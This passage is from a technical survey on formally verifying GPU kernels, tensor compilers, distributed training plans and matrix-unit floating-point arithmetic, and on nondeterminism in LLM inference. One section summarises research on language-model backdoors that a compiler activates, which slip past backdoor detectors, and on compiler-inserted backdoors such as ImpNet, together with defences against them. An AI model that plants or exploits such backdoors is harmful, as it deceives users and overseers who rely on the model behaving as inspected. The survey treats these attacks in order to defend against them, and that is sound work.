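| Problems | Total | GPT-5.6 Terra: equivalent | Safe | Both | Claude Opus 5: equivalent | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
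| Matrix products | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Matrix products with further steps | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 30 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 30 | 23 | 22 |

Each model ran only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The run took 14 hours for GPT-5.6 Terra and 9 hours for Opus 5. Each model passed the safety check on 23 problems, though the two sets were not identical.

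A correct kernel can still fail a check. For one matrix product, Opus 5's first attempt was safe, but VerCors could not prove that every read stayed within its array. In the next attempt, the model kept the code unchanged but stated the array sizes at the start and again as a loop invariant, and VerCors accepted it. In Lean, the agent spent much of its time repeating proofs. Its collection of proved facts was emptied after each problem, so in more than 50 of the 60 runs it had to prove again that writing one more correct output leaves the earlier outputs correct.

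### Two rejected kernels

The kernel mentioned in the first section failed because its ReLU returned −0. Opus 5 had written this ReLU as the last step of a matrix product, and used the same test in its first three attempts. The table compares this ReLU with two later versions and with the one in the first section's CUDA kernel, which was not part of the experiment. The specification requires ReLU to return +0 when the input is −0 and NaN when the input is NaN.

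| ReLU | Result for −0 | Result for NaN | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y < 0 ? 0 : y` | −0 | NaN | rejected |
| `y <= 0 ? 0 : y` | +0 | NaN | rejected, although correct |
| `y > 0 ? y : (y != y ? y : 0)` | +0 | NaN | accepted |
| `y > 0 ? y : 0` (first section) | +0 | +0 | not tested, but wrong for NaN |

The test `y != y` in the accepted version is true only when `y` is NaN. The second version agrees with the specification on every input, but neither the solver nor the agent managed to prove that it does.

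The other rejection concerns the maximum that softmax subtracts from the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra computed it with CUDA's `fmaxf`, which ignores a NaN if its other argument is a number, whereas the specification's maximum returns NaN. For the scores 2, NaN and 1, the kernel subtracts 2 and the specification subtracts NaN. The checker rejected all five of Terra's attempts. Opus 5 copied the specification's maximum from the start and passed.

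Browne and colleagues count this as a genuine bit-level discrepancy. The two maxima differ, but the final softmax outputs probably would not differ on a real GPU. The exponential of the NaN score is NaN, which makes the sum of the exponentials, and therefore every output, NaN. The proof leaves the exponential uninterpreted, so it cannot assume that the exponential of NaN is NaN. The rejection is therefore correct for the theorem as stated.

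### A theorem about a translation

The Lean theorem is about the sequential program translated from the CUDA kernel, and Browne and colleagues trust their translator to preserve the kernel's meaning. If it mistranslated an index or a barrier, the theorem might not hold for the kernel. VerCors can confirm that the kernel has no data races, which the translation assumes, but it does not check the translation. The proof also depends on cvc5's answers being correct.

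The safety proof holds only for launches that meet the requirements the model wrote in the comments. The model's instructions are to require as little as possible, but no check enforces this. Both proofs concern source code, so a compiler that introduces fused multiply-adds can still change the last bits of the result.

### ProofWright

Browne and colleagues built on *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work in a similar way. Its AI agent added VerCors annotations to CUDA kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the same 100 first-level tasks. VerCors proved 74 of the kernels safe, at an average of about three minutes each.

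The agent depended heavily on a guide to VerCors, which it had compiled from ten worked examples and extended after each success. It verified 13 kernels with the examples but not the guide, and none with neither. Chatterjee and colleagues blame 17 of the 26 failures on the instability of the SMT solver. One correct matrix product failed verification until they deleted two terms from a sum inside its loop. They later verified the complete version by limiting which facts the solver could use at that point.

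ProofWright proved the results correct for only 14 kernels, all of them simple ones in which each thread computes one output by itself. Its proofs use integers or real numbers in place of floating-point numbers, so it would accept both of the ReLUs above that mishandle −0 or NaN. A proof in Rocq shows that two formulas are equal, and then a language model rewrites the formula as a VerCors annotation, against which VerCors checks the kernel. Chatterjee and colleagues checked the language model's translation only by hand, comparing the annotations with the formulas.

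Their own example shows why this step matters. The Rocq proof concerns $(x + |x|)/2$, which equals ReLU. The printed kernel and its annotation both have $x + |x|/2$, which gives 3 when $x$ is 2 and −1 when $x$ is −2. This may be a typo in the paper, but VerCors would accept such a kernel because the code and the annotation contain the same mistake. A translator with fixed rules, like the one Browne and colleagues use, can also be wrong, but people can inspect it once and correct it for every kernel.

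The success rates of the two systems are not comparable, since ProofWright attempted all 100 tasks and Browne and colleagues selected 30.

### Safety from the type system

Rust, whose compiler already rules out data races in ordinary CPU code, requires even less from the programmer. NVIDIA's *The Safety Model* explains how cuda-oxide, which compiles Rust for GPUs, extends this guarantee to kernels. In a vector addition, the output array accepts only a special kind of index. A program can get one only from a function that computes it from the thread's and block's numbers, and cannot pass it to another thread, so no two threads have the same index. An index beyond the end of the array gives no access.

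For a two-dimensional array, the row length is part of the type, so the compiler rejects a program that mixes two lengths. Without this check, threads that assumed different lengths could write to the same cell. For example, a thread at row 1, column 0 would write to cell 128 if it assumed rows of 128 cells, and so would a thread at row 0, column 128 if it assumed rows of 256.

These types cover kernels in which each thread writes its own cell. Code that uses shared memory, exchanges between the threads of a warp, or matrix units must be marked `unsafe`, and the programmer is responsible for it. The compiler also accepts an ordinary writable array as a kernel argument, which is a known hole because every thread then receives the same array. An optimization that is valid for CPUs can also break a kernel. Rust's compiler sometimes copies a function call into both branches of an `if`, which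 can separate threads that should meet at one barrier, so NVIDIA disables that optimization for GPU code.

A preview of proof support for cuda-oxide covers memory and barrier safety, but not correct results.

A related NVIDIA project, cuTile Rust, has a proof about the language rather than about individual kernels. According to *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU*, every program in the language's safe part is free of data races under the memory model of Tile IR, the intermediate language used in the proof. Array bounds still need run-time checks. The compiler removes those it can prove unnecessary and, where possible, performs others before the kernel launches.

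### When to write a new kernel

Checking the compiled code usually makes more sense for a fast kernel that already exists. TensorLean verified 56 FlashAttention instances without rewrites, while a Kuiper version would lack the asynchronous copies that make such kernels fast. Checking the PTX also removes the need to trust the compiler that produced it, whereas Kuiper's guarantee depends on its own translation to CUDA and on all of NVIDIA's compiler.

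Writing a new kernel together with its proof is more attractive when the kernel has to work for many sizes, number types and memory layouts. With SentryWard or Racer, each of the 716 configurations of Kuiper's matrix product would need its own check for every set of matrix sizes. Writing the two together also makes sense when no kernel exists yet, particularly if an AI model is going to write it.

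The choice of method also depends on the guarantee required. If the aim is only to exclude races and invalid accesses, Rust's types or VerCors annotations take much less work than a full proof. If the output has to match a reference bit for bit, the method of Browne and colleagues is the closest fit, though it requires fixing the order of addition. Kuiper alone is not enough to bound rounding error, but its kernels compile to PTX, so a tool such as TensorLean could in principle supply the bound.

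## Verifying compilers and graph rewrites

A verified kernel performs its own operation correctly, but a compiler usually decides which kernels run, in what order and in which number formats. Frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX pass a model's graph to a tensor compiler, such as Google's XLA, which rewrites the graph to make it faster and then generates code for the chip. Mistakes at this stage are common. The documentation of *SuperTensor-lean*, a graph optimizer written in Lean, cites a 2024 testing project that found 84 bugs in tensor compilers, 49 of which the developers confirmed.

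### What a compiler changes

| Change | Example | Effect on floating-point results |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | one kernel computes a matrix product and the ReLU after it | possible, if a value no longer rounds to 16 bits in between |
| Reordering | $(AB)x$ becomes $A(Bx)$ | yes, usually small |
| Layout | a matrix moves from row-by-row to column-by-column storage | none, if the order of addition stays the same |
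| Precision | a 16-bit operation runs in float32 | yes |
| Splitting | each of two devices adds half the terms of a sum | yes, because the order of addition changes |

When applied correctly, these rewrites don't change the result in exact arithmetic, and they can greatly reduce the amount of computation. If $A$ and $B$ are 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, computing $(AB)x$ takes about a billion multiplications, while computing $A(Bx)$ takes two million.

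### Proving the compiler or checking each compilation

A compiler can save an addition by replacing $x + 0$ with $x$. This rewrite is correct for every real number but fails for one floating-point value, −0. Adding +0 to −0 gives +0, but the rewritten program returns −0. MLIR, a framework that many tensor compilers build on, contained this rewrite until researchers reported it.

One way to prevent such errors is to prove the compiler correct once, by proving that both sides of every rewrite agree on all inputs. Over float32, the proof for $x + 0 \to x$ fails at $x = -0$, so the compiler's developers have to drop the rule or replace it with $x + (-0) \to x$, which holds there. The proof then covers every program compiled later, but each change to the compiler needs a new proof.

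Translation validation leaves the compiler unverified and checks each compilation. A separate program, the validator, takes the compiler's input and output and tries to prove that the output refines the input. Suppose a network computes $\max(y, +0) + 0$, with a maximum that returns +0 when $y$ is −0. The maximum is then never −0, so removing the addition is harmless, and a validator can accept the compiled program even though the rewrite is wrong in general. The validator would reject the same rewrite applied to $y$ itself. Validation suits compilers that change every day, but it has to run again for every model and may not finish.

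Either kind of proof is only as strict as the semantics of the source program. Many compilers have flags that relax those semantics. One LLVM flag, for example, lets the compiler ignore the sign of a zero. The source program then allows either zero as the result, so replacing $x + 0$ with $x$ becomes a correct refinement.

### CompCert and embedded networks

CompCert, which *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes as the first realistic verified compiler for C, is an example of proving a compiler correct once. A Coq proof shows that if a C program has no undefined behavior and CompCert compiles it, the assembly code does only what the C program allows. The semantics includes IEEE 754 arithmetic, so compilation preserves the order and rounding of a float32 sum.

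This is useful for a small network on a microcontroller, where inference may be a few C functions. Kellison, Appel and colleagues bounded the rounding error of a sparse matrix product in C with a toolchain that builds on CompCert's definition of C, so their bound also holds for the assembly code CompCert generates from it. The theorem does not cover the processor or the accuracy of library functions such as the exponential. CompCert also generates no GPU code, and projects that want its guarantee have to give up their usual compiler.

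### Validators for MLIR and LLVM

The validator mlir-tv compares a function before and after MLIR transforms it, using an SMT solver to search for an input on which the two versions give different results. Modeling every bit of every floating-point operation would be slow, so mlir-tv treats addition as an unknown function with a few known properties. For example, swapping the operands doesn't change the result, and a NaN operand gives NaN. If the two versions give the same results for every function with these properties, they also do so for float32 addition. Otherwise, the reported difference may be a false alarm. In tests on 57 pairs of functions, this abstraction was on average 13.6 times as fast as the bit-level model.

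For compilers that may reorder sums, mlir-tv has a looser mode in which a sum depends only on which terms it contains. Two lists $A$ and $A'$ contain the same terms if

$$\sum_{x \in A} f(x) = \sum_{x \in A'} f(x)$$

for every function $f$ from terms to integers of a sufficient size, so the solver looks for an $f$ that makes the sums differ. A successful check in this mode does not imply equal bits.

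In a test on seven compilation steps for three small networks, mlir-tv validated all seven for a text classifier. For the two image classifiers, the last two steps contained operations it did not support. The tool also had to be set to ignore one real discrepancy, because MLIR started some sums at +0 where only −0 leaves every result unchanged. It validated 433 of 2,467 pairs of functions from MLIR's own unit tests.

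Many compilers next translate MLIR into LLVM's intermediate language, for which the standard validator is Alive2. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) points out that Alive2 gives only bounded guarantees and can time out on long instruction sequences. In the paper's system, Trivet, a language model writes a refinement proof in Lean that can cover loops and integers of any width. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model.

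### Rewrites with proofs

In *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-Level Scheduling Rewrites*, Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) used Coq to prove a library of rewrites correct for a small tensor language called ATL. A programmer writes a simple program, such as one that adds each element of a list to the one before it, and then names the theorems to apply. One theorem might split the loop into blocks of eight. A list of 20 elements needs three blocks, and the last reaches four places past the end, so the rewritten program includes a test that guards those places. Coq produces the optimized program together with a proof that it equals the original. Programmers can add their own rewrites without weakening this guarantee, because each one needs a proof.

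The generated C code performs about as well as code from Halide, an established tool for such optimizations. But ATL uses real numbers, while the C code uses floats. The 2022 theorems also only relate one ATL program to another, so they don't cover the translation to C. Liu, Bernstein and colleagues followed up with a verified compiler for ATL in *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (2024).

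*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) verifies rewrites from the algebraic simplifier of XLA, a compiler in daily use. The simplifier contains 175 rules, which XLA's developers had checked only with unit tests. TensorRight restates a rule in its own language and uses an SMT solver to prove it automatically for tensors with any number of dimensions and any size.

A proof for lists would not be enough, because a rule can hold for lists and fail for matrices. In one such rule, the left side keeps the first half of a tensor along each dimension, and the right side keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every entry whose indices, counting from 0, are all at least 1. For the list $(a, b, c, d)$, the left side keeps $(a, b)$ and the right side keeps $(a, c)$, but both become $(a, 0)$, so the rule holds. For a four-by-four matrix, each side keeps four entries and sets only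 one of them to zero. The top-left entry is the same on both sides, but the other two can differ, so the rule fails.

Arora and colleagues handle this by showing that only a few dimensions can matter to any one failure. If a rule fails for a tensor with many dimensions, removing the irrelevant ones leaves a smaller counterexample. For a rule that reads a tensor in $n$ ways and has $m$ conditions, it is enough to check up to

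$$\binom{n}{2} + m$$

dimensions of each kind, and at least one. For 110 of the 115 rules that TensorRight proved, a single case was enough, and 108 took less than a second.

| Kind of rule | In XLA | Expressed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Exponentials, powers and the like | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums, matrix products, convolutions | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Changes of layout, such as reshaping | 29 | 0 | 0 |
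| Others, such as slicing and padding | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| All | 175 | 121 | 115 |

For most of the rules about sums, a person had to suggest how the terms on one side of the rule correspond to those on the other. The proofs can also let a compiler apply a rule in more cases. XLA's developers had limited a rule about padding to simple cases, with the comment "we cowardly refuse to think about it", and TensorRight proved a version without the limit.

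TensorRight covers booleans, integers and real numbers, but not floats, so it would accept the faulty rewrite of $x + 0$. The 48 rules in *SuperTensor-lean* come with Lean proofs that hold in any commutative ring, a number system in which addition and multiplication obey the usual laws of algebra. These proofs don't cover floats either, because float addition is not associative. They do cover integers that wrap around on overflow, so the rules are exact for the integer sums of a quantized network. The project can also generate CUDA, but the theorem it lists for the translation into loops appears, judging by its name, only to compare the number of kernels with the number of operations.

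Other Lean projects are at an earlier stage or prove different properties. *TenCert*, from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, is described as "Verified tensor compilation in Lean". So far it packages three components, including TensorLib, the library that FloatLib's developers used for comparison, and its description includes no theorem about a compiler. Koonce (2026), in *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, generates training programs from Lean and proves their gradients correct over the real numbers, then relies on an unverified compiler, either XLA or IREE, to produce the GPU code. Koonce compares the two compilers' results, which may reveal a bug in one of them but proves neither correct.

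### One model on many devices

Large models do not fit on one chip, so the compiler or the engineers have to split them. In the layer from the first section, the second output is $1 + 12 + 0.5 = 13.5$. Suppose one device computes the 12 and another the 0.5. They must exchange and add these partial sums, an operation known as all-reduce, before one of them adds the constant 1 and applies ReLU. If both devices add the constant before the all-reduce, the result is 14.5.

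*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks for errors like this by comparing the graph of a model on one device with the graph of its distributed version. It takes a record of which part of each tensor every device holds and uses it to cut both graphs into matching stages. The SMT solver Z3 then tries to prove each pair of stages equal.

TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula, so checking a few entries can cover millions, and Lu and colleagues prove that equality for the small tensors implies equality for the full ones. The tool took 8 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours to verify one for training DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 GPUs.

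TrainVerify detected all 14 known bugs that Lu and colleagues reproduced from three training systems, each within a minute. It also found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework it builds on. In one example program, several devices split a long text between them, but each numbered the positions in its part as if that part came first.

These plans are for training, which includes the computation that inference performs, but a company that serves the model would have to check its own inference plan. The proofs use real numbers and assume that the kernels and the communication library are correct. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of whether two frameworks' versions of the same model are equivalent.

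### Wrong words from Claude

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's language model Claude received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to a routing error, a misconfigured server, and a bug in XLA's compiler for Google's TPU chips. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable next token at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. Its engineers added a workaround and later found the cause. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA ran some of the operations in float32 because the chip's vector processor works in that format, so two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token disagreed.

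For example, suppose a program finds the largest probability and keeps every token that reaches it. If that probability is 0.501 in float32, it rounds to 0.5 in bfloat16. If the program then compares the bfloat16 probabilities with the float32 maximum, no token reaches 0.501, so it discards even the most likely token.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. The engineers did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens. Approximate top-k may miss a few of the least probable tokens on its list, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong ones. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the top-k, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual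 evaluations did not catch it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. The company switched to an exact top-k and ran more of the operations in float32.

Catching both faults would have taken two theorems. For the first, a proof that XLA follows its own rules would not have helped, because a flag that is on by default permits the extra precision. The theorem has to be about the sampling code: for every list of probabilities, and for every choice of formats that the flag allows, a most probable token stays in the selection. For the second, the theorem is

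$$\max_i p_i \in \mathrm{topk}(p) \quad \text{for every list } p \text{ and every batch size,}$$

where $\mathrm{topk}(p)$ contains the probabilities that the operation returns. The proof would have to cover the compiled TPU code, since the same operation gave correct results on a CPU. None of the systems above proves either theorem. TensorRight and TrainVerify could not even state the first one, because over the real numbers 0.501 is the same number in both formats.

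### Compilers that activate a backdoor

An attacker can exploit such differences. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models that behave normally until an unmodified compiler processes them. Before compilation, a trigger in the input had no effect, and four backdoor detectors did not flag the models. After compilation, the trigger controlled the model's answer every time, while the answers to clean inputs stayed the same. The attack worked on six models with three commercial compilers and two kinds of hardware.

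Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, none of which were known to have been prepared for such an attack. They found inputs that acted as natural triggers in 31 of them. They searched for these triggers deliberately, so the result does not mean that users of those models are likely to encounter one by accident.

The attack requires only a difference in rounding, not a compiler bug, as with the backdoors of Zombori and colleagues. A proof over the real numbers therefore offers little protection. Bit-exact compilation would prevent the attack, as would a proved error bound smaller than the model's margin on the given input. Without either, a developer can at least run backdoor detectors on the compiled program instead of the original model.

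A malicious compiler is a different threat. *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* (Schneier, 2022) quotes the researchers behind ImpNet, a backdoor that the compiler inserts. Inspecting the training data or the original model cannot reveal the backdoor, because it is in neither. Translation validation should help, even if it reasons in exact arithmetic, because the compiled program computes a different function from the original and the validator does not trust the compiler. But the validator has to cover the whole program, including the operations that current validators skip.

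### From PTX to machine code

Few proofs about NVIDIA GPUs cover the last translation, from PTX to machine code, which `ptxas` performs. Proving `ptxas` correct would require its source code, which NVIDIA does not publish. Translation validation can work from the input and output alone, but it requires a semantics for the output. Researchers have built a validator for LLVM's translation to ARM machine code, which is publicly documented, but NVIDIA's machine code has no such documentation.

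Reverse engineering can supply part of what is missing. Stapleton, working alone with AI coding agents, recovered the instruction encoding of NVIDIA's GB10 chip. He or she fed small test programs to NVIDIA's compiler and examined the output, studied an open-source compiler for the same family of chips, and ran instructions on the chip itself. Stapleton also adjusted a model of each arithmetic operation until it matched the hardware bit for bit. In October 2026, the resulting software ran a 35-billion-parameter language model without any of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, and its output matched an exact reference calculation on the CPU.

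This suggests two ways to close the gap. A verified compiler could generate the machine code directly, bypassing `ptxas`, or a validator could decode the output of `ptxas` and compare it with the PTX. Stapleton's toolchain does neither, since it relies on tests rather than proofs. For nine mathematical functions, the tests covered all $2^{32}$ possible inputs, which is as good as a proof for that chip. Instructions with two 32-bit inputs have too many input combinations to test exhaustively. The rules about when a thread must wait for memory are even harder to establish, because violating them may cause an error only rarely.

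The recovered encoding also applies to a single chip, and NVIDIA can change it in the next generation. The driver can translate PTX on the user's computer, so a validator would have to run there too, unless the developer ships machine code for each supported GPU and prevents the driver from translating the PTX again.

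## Comparing the formal model with the hardware

Even a complete chain of proofs down to machine code would depend on a formal model of what each instruction does. Researchers have to test whether a chip matches that model by running both on the same inputs and comparing the output bits, because mathematics cannot prove that a physical chip behaves as the model specifies.

IEEE 754 defines the result of an ordinary float32 addition. Matrix units do most of the arithmetic in a large model, but their vendors publish no comparable definition. Koska and colleagues instead define the result of a matrix instruction as the exact product over the real numbers. TorchLean has no proofs about tensor cores.

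### How a matrix unit adds

A matrix instruction computes many dot products at once, each of the form $d = c + \sum_k a_k b_k$, where $c$ is the running total from earlier instructions. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, present a simulator that reproduces these results bit for bit. For 16-bit inputs on an NVIDIA GPU, it computes each output in five steps:

1. Multiply each pair exactly and write the product as a significand times a power of two.
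2. Find the largest exponent, $e_{\max}$, among the products and $c$.
3. Cut off the part of every term below $2^{e_{\max}-F}$.
4. Add what remains exactly.
5. Cut the total down to a float32 number, without ever rounding up.

The constant $F$ depends on the GPU generation. Suppose $c = 0$, one of the four products is $4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$, and the other three are each $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. The exact total is 16,777,220.5. The largest exponent is 24, so step 3 discards the bits below $2^{24-F}$.

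| GPU | $F$ | Smallest part kept | Each 1.5 becomes | Total after step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 23 | 2 | 0 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| A100 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 16,777,219 | 16,777,218 |
| H100, B200 | 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 16,777,220.5 | 16,777,220 |

Adding the same products in ordinary float32 gives 16,777,220 or 16,777,222, depending on the order. The V100 and A100 return neither value, so a specification built from IEEE additions cannot match these chips, whatever order the additions are done in.

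The V100 result also violates the dot-product bound derived earlier for operations that round to nearest. For these four products the bound allows an error of about 4, and the actual error is 4.5. A sound bound has to follow the five steps. For $n$ products of 16-bit inputs in the normal range, let $P$ be the size of the largest term and $S$ the total after step 4. At most $n$ terms lose anything in step 3, each less than $2^{-F}P$, and step 5 loses less than $2^{-23}|S|$. The error of one instruction is therefore at most

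$$n\,2^{-F}P + 2^{-23}|S|,$$

which is about 10 for the V100 in the example.

A matrix unit can return a smaller result when one of its inputs grows. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* traces this problem to adding many terms without normalizing in between. Suppose the V100 model adds three products of 1.5 to a running total of 16,777,215. The largest exponent is 23, so each 1.5 becomes 1 and the result is 16,777,218. If the running total is 16,777,216 instead, each 1.5 becomes 0 and the result falls to 16,777,216. A verifier therefore cannot bound a chip's outputs by running it only on the two ends of an input range.

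The values of the products don't determine the result either. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, added two products of $2^{-23}$ to a product of 2.25. The V100 returned $2.25 + 2^{-22}$ when the 2.25 came from $1.5 \times 1.5$, but 2.25 when it came from $1 \times 2.25$. The hardware stores the first product as $2.25 \times 2^0$ and the second as $1.125 \times 2^1$. Because the second has a larger exponent, step 3 cuts off one more low-order bit from the products being added to it.

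Some matrix instructions are simpler. NVIDIA's 64-bit instructions and AMD's 32-bit and 64-bit ones behave as chains of standard fused multiply-adds, which existing floating-point libraries define. Integer sums are exact unless they overflow.

### Recovering undocumented arithmetic

To find the order in which a unit adds products, Xie and colleagues set one product to a huge number $X$, another to $-X$, and all the others to the same tiny number $y$. Any $y$ that the unit adds to $X$ before adding $-X$ disappears. Dividing the output by $y$ gives the number of terms that joined the sum after $X$ and $-X$ canceled. Repeating this with $X$ and $-X$ in different places reveals the whole order. To find $F$, they computed $-1 + 1 + \epsilon$ and halved $\epsilon$ until the output no longer equaled $\epsilon$.

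They then compared the simulator with seven NVIDIA GPUs and two AMD GPUs on more than a million random inputs for each instruction. Every output matched, except that for some instructions the bits that distinguish one NaN from another differed.

Earlier models did much worse. Hickmann and Bradford modeled the V100 from hand-made tests. In *FTTN* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues applied targeted tests to NVIDIA and AMD units, and *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) gives formulas that generate such tests for different formats. Khattak and Mikaitis turned each description into a program and ran it on 100,000 random 16-bit inputs between −128 and 128. The table shows how often each program's output differed from the GPU's.

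| Model | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickmann and Bradford | 55.4% | not covered | not covered |
| Li and colleagues | 45% | 15.5% | 13% |
| General test formulas | 22.5% | 15.5% | 13% |
| Khattak and Mikaitis | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 45% figure is partly a guess, because Li and colleagues had not determined how many products the V100 adds in one step, and Khattak and Mikaitis assumed it adds one.

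A targeted test can find only a feature that its designer thought of. Unexplained mismatches on random inputs revealed the different treatment of $1.5 \times 1.5$ and $1 \times 2.25$. A mismatch that a user reported on GitHub led to the discovery of another feature. For extremely small bfloat16 inputs, the hardware does not let $e_{\max}$ fall below a fixed limit, which is −132 on the A100 and −133 on the H100. A model without this limit disagreed with the A100 on only 0.006% of inputs in one range of tiny numbers and passed all 100,000 tests in another such range.

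Khattak and Mikaitis's final models cover 11 NVIDIA GPUs and match the hardware on sets of ten million random inputs, and on one set of 100 million. Sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers allow about $10^{77}$ inputs, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that the arithmetic is too simple for many special cases to go unnoticed. This is plausible, but several earlier studies of the same arithmetic missed the limit on $e_{\max}$.

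Researchers have also written three generations of tensor cores as formulas for an SMT solver. The solver can look for an input on which two candidate designs give different results, and running that input on the chip then rules out at least one of them. Researchers have also used the solver to compare two software methods for multiplying float32 matrices on 16-bit tensor cores, and found that the newer method, designed to be more accurate, is less accurate on some inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis prefer to find test inputs with general formulas because the solver's running time has no upper limit.

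In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) independently found the same values of $F$ for 16-bit inputs on the A100 and H100 generations. Their simulator matched the hardware on 100,000 random pairs of 16 × 16 matrices. It takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a laptop-class processor, which is fast enough to recheck selected layers but too slow to serve a model.

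### Other formats, AMD and the newest chips

Instructions for 8-bit inputs can be much less precise. On the H100, one of the two PTX instructions that Khattak and Mikaitis tested uses $F = 13$, so a term loses any part smaller than 1/8,192 of the leading power of two. For the other, `mma.sync`, NVIDIA's compiler converts the numbers to 16 bits and uses the more precise 16-bit circuits. On the B200, $F$ is 25 for 8-bit inputs. A bit-exact proof about PTX therefore needs a separate arithmetic model for each instruction and GPU generation.

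AMD changed its design more radically. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) models three generations, CDNA 1 to 3, and checks the models on ten million random inputs. For 16-bit floats, CDNA 1 adds up to four products and the running total exactly and rounds once. CDNA 2 adds the products in pairs with ordinary float32 additions but replaces subnormals with zero. CDNA 3 truncates the products as NVIDIA does, then rounds the final result to nearest. According to these models, all three return 16,777,220 for the four products above.

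CDNA 3 also rounds the running total toward minus infinity when aligning it with larger products. Xie and colleagues computed $2048 \times 2048 - 2048 \times 2048 - 0.000001$ and got −0.25. A unit that rounds toward zero would return 0, far closer to the right answer.

A published model can contain mistakes. The text of *MMA-Sim* gives 31 fractional bits for one step on CDNA 3, but Khattak and colleagues measured 32, and the simulator's code also uses 32. Anyone who had copied the text's description into a proof assistant would have proved theorems about arithmetic that differs from the chip's. Running the formal definition on the published test inputs would catch such an error.

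The evidence is thinner for the newest chips. Khattak and colleagues had no access to CDNA 4. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* includes tests on NVIDIA's GB300, but it describes a matrix instruction as an exact sum followed by one rounding, without the truncation in step 3. Its experiments compare kernels that run on the same chip, so they might not show whether the chip truncates. Stapleton's model of the GB10, mentioned in the previous section, was tuned only against that chip.

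### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model can give two different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this rarely happens because GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order and add their results to a shared total as they arrive, though that is a popular explanation. The company found that computing a token usually involves no such additions (Willison, 2025). Each kernel returns the same bits when given the same arrays.

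The arrays differ because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Willison quotes the company as saying that servers running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

Batch size can affect the result because it changes the shape of the matrices, and NVIDIA's cuBLAS library chooses a kernel by shape. With a small batch, a layer has too few outputs to keep the whole GPU busy, so the library may divide each sum among several thread blocks and add the partial results (split-K). With a large batch, one block can compute each sum from start to finish. For example, adding 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right in float32 gives 1. If one block adds the first two terms and another adds the last two, rounding removes the 1 from both partial sums and the total is 0.

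Real differences are usually much smaller, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a small difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change every token after it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites measurements on a seven-billion-parameter model running in bfloat16. Varying the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation changed the model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points and the length of its answers by thousands of tokens.

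A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote matrix multiplication, attention and a common normalization layer so that each adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different completions with standard kernels and one with the new kernels. The new matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than cuBLAS. A job that took 26 seconds in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, took 42 seconds with all the new kernels.

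LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another serving program, built on the new kernels within two weeks. DeepSeek went further with its V4 model, replacing cuBLAS with its own batch-invariant library and avoiding split-K wherever it could, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior*. DeepSeek reports that its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as standard split-K in most major cases, so the 20% slowdown is not inevitable.

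In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even when the user does not care about reproducibility, and that each kernel must be rewritten. Their system generates tokens with fast ordinary kernels, then recomputes them with a fixed order of addition and discards any that differ. Although they call this "verified speculation", it checks tokens by computing them a second time rather than by formal proof.

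*Taming Bitwise Behavior* shows that software can also reproduce the order of addition in a closed-source library. The paper uses experiments to infer where cuBLAS divides each sum. Its kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on the GB300, GB200 and H100 in every test, except in cases affected by a bug the paper identifies in cuBLAS.

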